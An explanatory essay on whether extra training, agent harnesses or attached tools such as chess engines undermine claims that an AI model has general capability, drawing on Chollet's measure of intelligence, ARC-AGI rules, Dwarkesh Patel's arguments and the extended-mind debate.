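# Whether special training or external tools undermine the claim that an AI model has general capability

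## What is claimed when a model is called general, and which kinds of help are disputed

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task, while a narrow one does a single job or a few similar ones. Researchers and companies often test general-purpose models with help, such as extra training on the kind of task in the test, or a separate program that does part of the work. They disagree about what a good score with help shows about the model, and about whether a model that fails without help lacks the ability. This matters in safety testing, because a tester who wrongly concludes from a badly run test that a model lacks an ability may clear a dangerous model for release.

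Suppose a language model, a program that continues text, plays chess badly, losing track of the pieces and sometimes offering illegal moves. Its developer trains it further on a large collection of games, and it then plays well. Another team instead lets the original model send each position to a chess engine, a program that only searches for good moves, and it then plays as well as the engine. The dispute is over which of these three systems, if any, shows general capability.

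The case is imaginary, but each answer has some support. Nobody trained the unaided player specifically for chess, so any skill it shows comes from broad training. The player with extra training can really play, though it may have gained nothing outside chess. The player with the engine contributes almost no chess skill of its own, but it must recognise that a position should go to an engine and call the engine correctly, a skill that would also help it use a calculator or a database.

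The dispute arises partly because "general" has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, applies "general-purpose" to systems that perform a variety of tasks, and gives chess programs as an example of narrow AI. It counts even models that predict protein structures as general-purpose, because developers can adapt them to other problems in biology. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are more demanding, and they differ from one another. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines AGI as the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model with a thousand specialised programs attached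 could conceivably meet Sunehag's definition and fail ARC Prize's. In this dispute, general capability means ability across many kinds of task, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Most of the disagreement is about how important that last condition is.

### How a model comes to do a task

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts how passages from an enormous collection of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The text presumably includes plenty of chess games and commentary, so even the "unaided" player has had some exposure to chess.

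Post-training is any training after a model's original training. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and the training makes similar output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and the training makes those more likely. A developer could use either for chess, with masters' games as the examples or wins as the reward. Both make lasting changes to the model's weights, and both take little computation compared with the original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much. The aim can be broad, such as following instructions, or as narrow as one test. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026)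 separates general-purpose post-training from training for a specific benchmark (a standard test set).

Some systems keep training during the test. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles, each with a few solved examples from which the solver has to infer a rule. Before answering, a system can fine-tune its model on those examples, often along with altered copies of them. This also changes the weights, but in response to the same problem the system is about to be judged on.

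Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. A user can put solved examples before the question, or ask for the reasoning step by step. To compare these methods with training, Davidson and colleagues estimated a "compute-equivalent gain". If help lets a model trained with computation *C* reach a score that would otherwise have required *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*. They estimated a gain above 26 for solved examples on one set of language tests, and above 9 for step-by-step reasoning on many benchmarks. The estimates rely on other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues do not put much confidence in any single one, but the general size of the effect is hard to dismiss.

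The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe it as the layer that assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls, checks its output and determines when to retry or stop. They write the model's next action as

*a*ₜ ~ π_θ( · | *c*(*s*ₜ) ),

where *s*ₜ is everything on record at step *t*, *c* is the harness's selection from that record, and π_θ is the model with weights θ. The model acts on the selection alone. It carries nothing from one step to the next unless the harness puts it back into the input, so a chess harness that discards earlier reasoning produces a player with no long-term plans, whatever the weights could support. A harness can also generate a hundred candidate answers and submit the one that a checking program rates highest. (Testers use "harness" for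 the software that sets and grades a test as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that the evaluation harness, and the software that lets a model act the agent harness. The dispute is about the agent harness.)

An external engine is a separate program that does part of the task, such as a chess engine, a calculator or a proof checker. Adding one can leave the model itself unchanged, but developers often train the model to use the engine as well. Davidson and colleagues discuss Toolformer, a fairly small language model whose developers fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a search engine and some other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken over 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. That result cannot be attributed entirely to the tools or entirely to the fine-tuning. An engine's output can also be used to train a model, so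 that the help ends up in the model's weights. Sunehag notes that a neural network trained on the values a chess engine assigns to moves can play strongly with no search at all during play.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

A model's performance is what it did under the conditions of a particular test, while its capability is what it would reliably do under suitable conditions. A grandmaster who loses a game while running a fever, for example, has performed badly but is still capable of playing well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes much the same distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully manifesting it.

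"Reliably" and "suitable" are both open to interpretation. Anthropic gives the example of a model that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone who needs one good proof and someone who runs a customer-service desk could reasonably disagree about whether this model "can do" the task. As for suitable conditions, the *International AI Safety Report* refers only to "specific conditions", and *Position* (2025) points out that theories of capability differ enough that scores based on them are not directly comparable.

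Elicitation is prompting, further training or tooling meant to bring out an ability the model already has. Some of it only repairs a faulty task. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken. Other cases are harder to classify. Training a model on chess games might bring out an ability it already had or teach it a new one, and its score would rise either way. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a gain in performance alone cannot show which occurred.

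### What a score belongs to

Suppose four teams give a model, M, the same 100 chess puzzles. All the figures are invented.

| Weights | Harness | Tools | Preparation for chess | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M as released | One prompt per puzzle | None | None intended | 20 |
| M as released | Sends illegal moves back for another try | None | Rules of chess, inside the harness | 35 |
| M after training on games | One prompt per puzzle | None | A million games | 75 |
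| M as released | Forwards each position to the engine | Chess engine | Harness and engine, both specific to chess | 100 |

Any of the teams might announce a result for M, but "M scored 35" omits the harness, the tools and the preparation. In the third row, it is also debatable whether the weights are still M's.

Real scores also vary with the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard harness and 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating six leading models in the standard harness. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different harnesses. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complains that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation.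 The complaint is correct, though OpenAI had an obvious motive for making it, having just scored badly in someone else's harness.

How much the harness matters in general is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often matters more than the choice of model. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) separated the two effects statistically across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and to models of similar strength, and any pool that mixes strong and weak models will show a wide spread between models.

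*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) objects that a gap between harnesses means little until someone compares it with the variation between repeated runs of the same harness. In its own trials of three harnesses on seven models, each harness scored highest with at least one model, and on average no pair differed. A gap of a few points may therefore be noise, but noise is a much less plausible explanation for the largest gap that Zhang and colleagues cite, nearly 48 points for a single model. Either way, a report of the result should name the harness, because a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it, a claim about a testing configuration.

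### Four questions to ask of any help

To interpret the score of a system that had help, readers need to know who supplied the help, how much knowledge of the task it contains, whether it was finalized before anyone knew the task, and whether it helps on other tasks.

The help may come from the developer, the tester, the user or the model itself. If M has only a place to run code and writes its own chess engine during a game, that engine is M's work in a way that a downloaded one is not. Who counts as the supplier depends partly on what Sunehag calls the system boundary. If the boundary encloses only the model, a prompt that the harness composes is outside input. If it encloses the whole workflow, the same prompt is a product of the system's own computation, and only a hint from outside the workflow counts as assistance. Sunehag requires a comparison to use the same boundary throughout. This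 rule is easy to break because people who say that a model "knows" something sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the whole workflow.

Tools differ in how much knowledge of the task they contain. In chess, a file for notes contains none, a program that rejects illegal moves contains the rules, and an engine contains practically everything a player needs. This knowledge can be easy to miss. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar puzzle games, warns that even a hand-picked choice of tools can raise scores on the games without improving anything else.

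The timing of help matters even when the help is identical. A calculator that comes with every copy of a model is different from the same calculator attached by someone who has learned that the test is arithmetic. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparation for the particular games that ARC Prize has published from preparation for games of that type, for instance by training on synthetic lookalikes. Its official scores are for systems with neither. Outsiders can rarely verify that a system had no such preparation, because it may be hidden in the weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a model that used the colour codes of the ARC puzzles although they appeared nowhere in the harness. The model had probably learned them in training, whether or not anyone intended it.

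Carry-over is improvement on tasks other than those the help was for. Davidson and colleagues observe that help added after the initial training is often specific to one domain, whereas the gains from more pre-training tend to be general. Their most uneven example is InstructGPT, which its developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning improved its ability to follow instructions as much as increasing training computation more than 3,900-fold would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. The amount of stored knowledge is not a reliable sign of narrowness, however. Sunehag points out that a large table of answers can help across a wide family of tasks, while a short and elegant method may help with very few.

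For the chess engine, all four answers count against calling the model general: people supplied the engine, it contains nearly all the chess skill, they attached it because the task was chess, and it is useless for anything else. The answers for a calculator are mixed. People supplied it and it does all the arithmetic, but the model may have had it from the start, and it is useful in many subjects.

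People weigh these answers differently depending on which of four views of generality they hold. The first is that special preparation counts against generality, because the score partly reflects the work of the people who did the preparing. The second treats a model and its tools as one system and judges what the whole system can do. The third is that failure without help may show only that the testers did not bring out an ability the model has. Finally, some researchers think that generality is a matter of degree, or that it is the wrong target.

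## The view that special preparation counts against generality

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so the skill is good evidence of an ability to learn, which would presumably have worked on other things too. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that this inference fails for machines. Chollet, who was then at Google and later co-founded ARC Prize, points out that a program can play superb chess without learning anything, because its programmers did the learning. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its builders learned how to make a chess machine, but neither the machine nor their know-how turned out to be much use beyond similar board games.

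### Buying skill

Chollet describes developers as "buying" skill, and one way they do this is by building in knowledge, which he calls priors. If an engineer studies a question from an intelligence test, works out the solution and writes it as a program, the program will answer correctly, but the intelligence involved was the engineer's. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper that hold a proof.

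Developers can also use training data to produce skill without generality. This is harder to detect, because a system that improves with practice appears to be learning. Chollet's counterexample is a very large lookup table that stores game situations with the best action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. The table can handle only situations close to those it has stored, and adding data doesn't help it handle situations that are less similar. But a video game can generate unlimited practice situations, so a big enough table would eventually play any video game well.

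He thought that OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, was similar. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win. It also played a reduced version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

The paper's low opinion of neural networks is out of date. ARC Prize itself now accepts that the newest reasoning models can adapt to some problems unlike those in their training. But the paper's argument about evidence does not depend on that opinion. If a lookup table and a good learner can get the same score, nobody can tell from the score alone which of them took the test. Adding more tasks does not help if developers know them beforehand, since they can prepare a system for each task separately.

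### Skill relative to preparation

Chollet's remedy is to measure how efficiently a system turns preparation into skill. For a chosen range of tasks, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as

*I* = Avg_T [ ω · θ · Σ_C *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

where Avg_T is the average over the tasks *T*. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible run of practice with feedback, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system is good enough, so a system that gets there half the time earns roughly half the credit.

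The remaining terms measure information. Write *H*(*x*) for the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest one that outputs *x* when it has *y* to work from. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and *X*₀ the system as it was before practising the task. Then the system's priors are

*P* = [ *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *X*₀) ] / *H*(*S*),

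the share of the solution that the system already contained. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a language model loses almost nothing on an unfamiliar puzzle for knowing French history.

Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies. If *X*ₜ is the system at step *t* and *d*ₜ is what it sees at that step,

*E* = (1 / *H*(*S*)) · Σₜ [ *H*(*S* | *X*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *X*ₜ, *d*ₜ) ].

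Repeating something that the system has already absorbed adds nothing to *E*. A slow learner that still needs the repetition has to count it.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor success in practice supplies:

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *X*₀) / *H*(*S*),

where *R* is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If *R* is also good enough for the test, *GD* is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence, however high its score.

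In a hypothetical example, two models each solve 75 of 100 levels of a puzzle game after the same few practice levels, and the shortest program that can do this is 1,000 bits long. The first model, which has had only broad training, starts with 100 bits of the solution and gets 300 more from practice, so 600 bits come from neither source. The second model's developers trained it on thousands of similar games, so it starts with 800 bits and gets 100 from practice, which leaves only 100.

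| | Priors *P* | Experience *E* | Difficulty *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly trained model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Model trained on lookalikes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

A leaderboard would show a tie, but if both models are certain to reach this level, the formula scores the first 13.5 times as high as the second, because ω and θ are the same for both and cancel. The first model could succeed with 600 bits missing because it doesn't need those exact bits. Any program that plays well enough will do, and the shortest one is used only for measurement.

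Nobody can do this calculation for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who took twenty years to master physics still understands physics, and the formula does little to account for that understanding. The view in this section needs only the weaker point that two models with equal scores can differ greatly in their ability to handle something new.

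### What the developers knew

Under the usual definition of generalization, which Chollet calls system-centric, a system generalizes if it handles situations it has not encountered before, even if its developers have. An engineer could look through a thousand photographs, write rules that tell the cats from the dogs, and then claim that the program generalizes to those same photographs because it had never processed them. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, so the photographs would have to be new to the engineer as well.

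Chollet also ranks generalization by how far it extends. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, and extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks in many domains. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks that people can handle, but he insists that people are specialized too.

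ARC Prize turned these ideas into rules for its puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* treats a system as generally intelligent if it can handle problems for which nobody specially built or trained it. Its official scores are meant to exclude two kinds of preparation, which it classes as two kinds of overfitting.

Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. It includes training on the published games and using any harness that someone built or configured after looking at them. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on every published game by replaying human players' moves.

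Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for games of this kind in general, whether through training or through strategies written into a harness. It is the more troublesome of the two because it can raise scores even on games that the developers have never seen. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. Eventually the training covers the area so densely that new puzzles differ little from ones the model has trained on. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, whether by accident or by design. A model trained this way resembles the lookup table, except that it stores ways of reasoning instead of moves.

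ARC Prize holds that future general systems will not need "task-specific external handholding". People do not need it, and ARC Prize's human testers had no briefing or tools. (The comparison slightly favors people, because a game could qualify if two of the ten people who tried it finished it, although six or more finished many of the games.) ARC Prize objects to help that is both specific to the task and supplied from outside. It expects harness techniques that prove general to move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did. Outside researchers first used that technique with GPT-3, and it later became part of OpenAI's o1.

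Help that is not specific to any task can also hide a missing ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides general intelligence into abilities taken from research on human cognition, and uses the phrase "capability contortions" for cases in which a system's strength in one ability covers for the lack of another. Its main example is long-term memory. A model that cannot form lasting memories of its work can still get by if every new request includes a long transcript of everything so far. This looks like memory to the user, but longer transcripts take more computation, and the method fails on work that builds up over weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar view of search tools that stand in for reliable recall. Their standard is stricter than ARC Prize's, because a developer could add either kind of help without knowing what the task will be.

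### Why companies train skill by skill

Late in 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion from how AI companies spend their money. Much of it goes to reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade them. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of cross-border leveraged buyouts. A data company hires an expert in such deals to assemble the documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy thousands of environments like this.

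In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever observes that models do very well on hard tests, yet when a user asks one to fix a bug, it may introduce a second bug, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that researchers let the tests influence their choice of training environments, perhaps unintentionally, and that models generalize poorly from what they practise. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble a more extreme version of the first.

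Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them in advance to use Excel and browse the web, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing, which is that they can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then the next small task, without anyone building a training pipeline for each.

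A later essay by Patel, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, quantifies the difference. By adulthood a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. For each further skill, hundreds of human experts then write examples and grading criteria. The model may attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

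The companies' spending is the weaker part of this evidence. A company might train a model on Excel in advance, even if the model could learn it on the job, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel concedes this for common tools like browsers, and replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one employer. That is probably true, but a company's spending still shows only which method is cheapest.

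Comparing how much practice people and models need is more direct. The standard objection is that evolution gave people their own pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for anything like a trained network. His other reply seems stronger. Even if evolution explained why models need so much text in their initial training, it would not explain why a model that has already had that training needs so much more practice than an educated adult to learn the next skill.

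### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that the companies could escape the dilemma by training a narrow but superhuman AI researcher, skill by skill, and having copies of it discover how to build a proper learner. His reason was that the researcher would lack learning abilities that children have.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He thinks AI research suits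 current models even better. He argues that in mathematics, finding new concepts matters more than settling a long list of conjectures, whereas an AI company gains directly from any recipe that makes training work better, whether or not anyone understands why.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that the models lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits how useful they are. He called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence", a system that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He gave up the second half of the dilemma, the step from "models need training skill by skill" to "AGI is not close", and now expects narrow systems to do the research that leads to general ones. But his diagnosis of present models is the same as it was a year earlier, and that diagnosis is the part of his argument that bears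 on whether a specially prepared model is general.

The mathematical results pose a different problem for the view. Developers had trained their models heavily on mathematics, but they could not have supplied the proof of a problem that nobody had solved. A model that finds such a proof has handled a situation new to its developers, so by Chollet's definition it has shown developer-aware generalization despite heavy preparation for the domain. The view can accommodate this, because on Chollet's scale it counts as broad generalization, which falls short of generality. *ARC Prize 2025* had also predicted that reasoning models would do well wherever training text covers the subject and answers can be checked automatically, as is the case in mathematics. But such a proof does show that a specially prepared model can do more than repeat what it was given.

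### If all training is preparation

Every capable model has been trained, so a critic can reply that all models are specially prepared, and that the view counts preparation against a model only when it happens to be visible. Patel put a version of this to Sutskever, suggesting that pre-training may itself be 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets without special training because the material is already somewhere in the text. Sutskever acknowledged that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data. If Patel is right, a language model that plays chess without extra training has still been prepared, and defenders of the view need a principle that distinguishes it from a model whose developers trained it on a million games.

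The natural way to tell special preparation from ordinary training, and the one that Chollet's developer-aware definition suggests, is by whether the developers knew the task. Chess games in the training data count little against generality if they arrived with the rest of the internet, but a lot if somebody collected them because a chess test was coming. Intelligence tests for people rest on a similar assumption, that nobody has practised the questions. The amount of training cannot be the criterion, since pre-training already supplies a huge amount. Timing does not work either, because a developer can add puzzles like those in the test to pre-training, and some later training is as broad as learning to follow instructions.

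This reply has a practical advantage because testers can keep tasks secret even when they cannot inspect a model's training. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as deliberately unlike the public ones.

Keeping a test secret does not settle how similar two tasks have to be before knowing one amounts to knowing the other. The developers of any language model know that users will want it to reason, and hardly anyone would call that special preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* applies a working rule based on program length. Two games are probably not distinct enough if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but this seems the right sort of rule because it treats novelty as a matter of degree and gives a way to measure it.

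The reply also conflicts with the formula, which counts as priors everything relevant that the system contained before practice, whatever the developers knew or intended. A model whose training data happened to include a million chess games has high priors for chess and so earns little credit for playing it well, even though it would count as unprepared if judged by what its developers knew. The formula is the better guide to what a chess score shows, because the games affect the weights in the same way whether or not anyone had a test in mind. The developers' knowledge is then a sign that priors may be high, but the underlying question is how much of the solution the system already had, which nobody can answer precisely for a model trained on much of the public internet.

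Developers could also try to anticipate every task a model will face and prepare it for each one. Patel accepts that they can do this for the common tasks of office work, and that the expense is worthwhile because a company can spread it over billions of sessions. A model prepared this way could be very useful without being general in Chollet's sense, and the difference would show only in work that nobody had anticipated. The amount of such work varies by job. Patel thinks software engineering involves a lot of it, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

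## The view that a model and its tools should be judged as one system

Some people would judge a model by what it can do with its training and tools, without discounting what they contribute. Similarly, an employer who hires an accountant does not mind that she trained for years, and expects her to use a spreadsheet.

The comparison with an accountant only partly defends heavy training. By Chollet's argument, an accountant's skill is better evidence that she could learn a different job than a heavily prepared model's skill is that the model could. In her current job, though, whether she learned quickly makes no difference, and her clients would be foolish to prefer a fast learner who does their accounts worse.

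The comparison is stronger for tools. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper, and nobody concludes that they can't multiply. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the example of Tetris, a video game in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. It cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's finding that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so pressing the button is part of how they work out the answer.

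A language model depends on outside software even more than a person does. Its weights only give a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, so another program must pick one, add it to the text and run the model again. Without that program, the model cannot even answer a question. Every test therefore needs some kind of harness, and even a minimal one reflects the tester's choice. People will mostly use the model in a finished product with a different harness.

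Using tools well is also an ability. Two models with the same code interpreter, a program that runs the code a model writes and returns the result, may differ greatly in how well they use it, as two people with the same spreadsheet do. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark describes it as basic human nature to build thinking systems that are part biological and part not. If so, people are in an unusual condition when they are tested without their tools.

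### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers think that a tool can be part of its user's mind.

In Clark and Chalmers's main example, a woman called Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

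Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They reply that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes Inga that way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook the same way.

Their general rule, which Clark calls the Parity Principle in *Memento's Revenge*, is that a process outside the head counts as part of a person's thinking if it would obviously count as thinking had it happened inside. If a Tetris player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the game does, most people would call that rotation part of the player's thinking. The button that rotates shapes on the screen triggers the same computation, so anyone who excludes it is assuming that thinking stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

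Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets three conditions: it is constantly available and he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, and he trusts what he reads there without checking. Clark and Chalmers consider a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier, but they are unsure about it because people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Clark thinks that a book in his home library fails the first three conditions and that the implant meets them. Looking things up on Google with a phone fails the trust condition.

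### Which of a model's tools would qualify

Neither Clark nor Chalmers wrote these conditions for software, but they are fairly easy to apply to it.

| Tool | Constantly available | Easy to access | Trusted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter in every copy of a product | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Memory file that the model writes and rereads | Yes, if always switched on | Yes | Yes, if nobody else can edit it |
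| Chess engine attached for a chess test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine in every copy of a product | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The interpreter does well on these conditions, although they concern stored information and an interpreter mainly does calculations. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, make a similar objection to applying them to pencils. The Parity Principle fits the interpreter better, because if a model's weights could reliably do the same calculation, everyone would count it as the model's own work. Trust is the condition it may not meet, because a good programmer reads the output sceptically. But she usually doubts her own code, and hardly ever the interpreter's ability to run it.

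A memory file is the closest match to Otto's notebook. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes one in Codex, the company's coding product. When the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up, the model can keep notes and search earlier windows for details it didn't write down. Because the model wrote the notes itself, they arguably satisfy even the fourth condition. At launch the feature was experimental, and the model had constant access to its notes only if the user turned the feature on in a settings file.

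*The Library Theorem* (2026), a paper about models with indexed file stores, treats a model with such a store as a different cognitive system rather than a model with a tool. Clark and Chalmers would presumably want this conclusion. The paper makes an exception for a model that ignores the store because it already "knows" the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard using a long transcript in place of memory as a way of hiding a missing ability. The two views are compatible if the first is about the whole system and the second is about the model.

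The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that notebooks and databases are in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their users have to be on guard in a way that nobody is with their own memory. A model whose memory file absorbs text from strangers' web pages has this problem. Clark answers that people accept a lot of what they see without checking it, which is why stage magic works. That is true, but a model that accepted everything in an exposed memory file would be easy to sabotage, so its developers would want it to check the contents.

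The trust condition seems wrong for judging capability anyway. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic acceptance of a model's answers is the main way teams of people and AI fail. A person who uses a model well therefore doesn't meet the condition, and counts as only consulting the model. Similarly, a model that double-checks a suspicious result from a tool is presumably more capable than one that doesn't, yet the condition would count the tool as less a part of the more careful model.

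A chess engine attached only for a chess test fails the availability condition. It meets the other two, and the model may rely on it completely, since a weak player cannot check moves that are better than any it would find. If the developer includes the engine in every copy of the model, the engine meets all three. These three conditions therefore give no reason to exclude an engine merely because it chooses every move. The fourth condition would exclude the engine because its moves are new to the model, but it would also exclude the interpreter's results.

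### Objections from philosophy

Adams and Aizawa think the argument rests on a mistake. They open by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They mean that something can interact closely with a thinker without being part of the thinker, just as the nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle.

Adams and Aizawa argue that showing a notebook is part of Otto's mind first requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognitive processes involve representations with a meaning of their own, unlike written words, which have meaning by convention. They also think these processes work in distinctive ways. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list better than the rest, and a notebook has no such pattern. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any science could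 cover the brain together with all tools, because tools are so varied.

Clark replies that a single brain cell doesn't think either, but is still part of something that does. The notebook need not think, so long as it has the right role in a larger system. To answer the objection about conventional meaning, he imagines Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their brains and read them later. Everyone would count those pictures as part of the Martians' memory, although the words in them get their meaning by convention. These replies answer the charge that he mistakes any close interaction for being part of a thinking system, but his view still depends heavily on what the right role is.

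Adams and Aizawa's criterion is hard to apply to AI because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has a meaning of its own. If nothing does, the criterion excludes both the model and its tools, so it cannot be used to draw a line between them.

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert offers a more modest alternative, that thinking relies heavily on tools but the tools stay outside the mind. He accepts that fully understanding human thinking requires studying its surroundings, but he argues that this doesn't make the surroundings part of the thinking. Fully understanding the German invasion of Poland requires studying the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. If both theories explain the same facts, he prefers the one that makes fewer changes to existing views.

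This disagreement matters less for testing AI than it might seem. Rupert and Clark can agree about how well Otto finds his way around with the notebook and how badly he does without it. Someone could therefore accept Rupert's theory and still think that a test should score a model together with its tools, although the extended mind thesis does support that practice.

The other main worry is that this view sets no limit on how far the mind extends. Rupert points out that anyone with a phone can easily get any listed number from directory assistance, and will believe whatever the operator says. By the first three conditions, such a person already believes the phone numbers of thousands of strangers, which is absurd. The fourth condition would prevent this, but Rupert thinks relying on it concedes the argument, because it makes conscious acceptance by the person in the traditional sense decisive.

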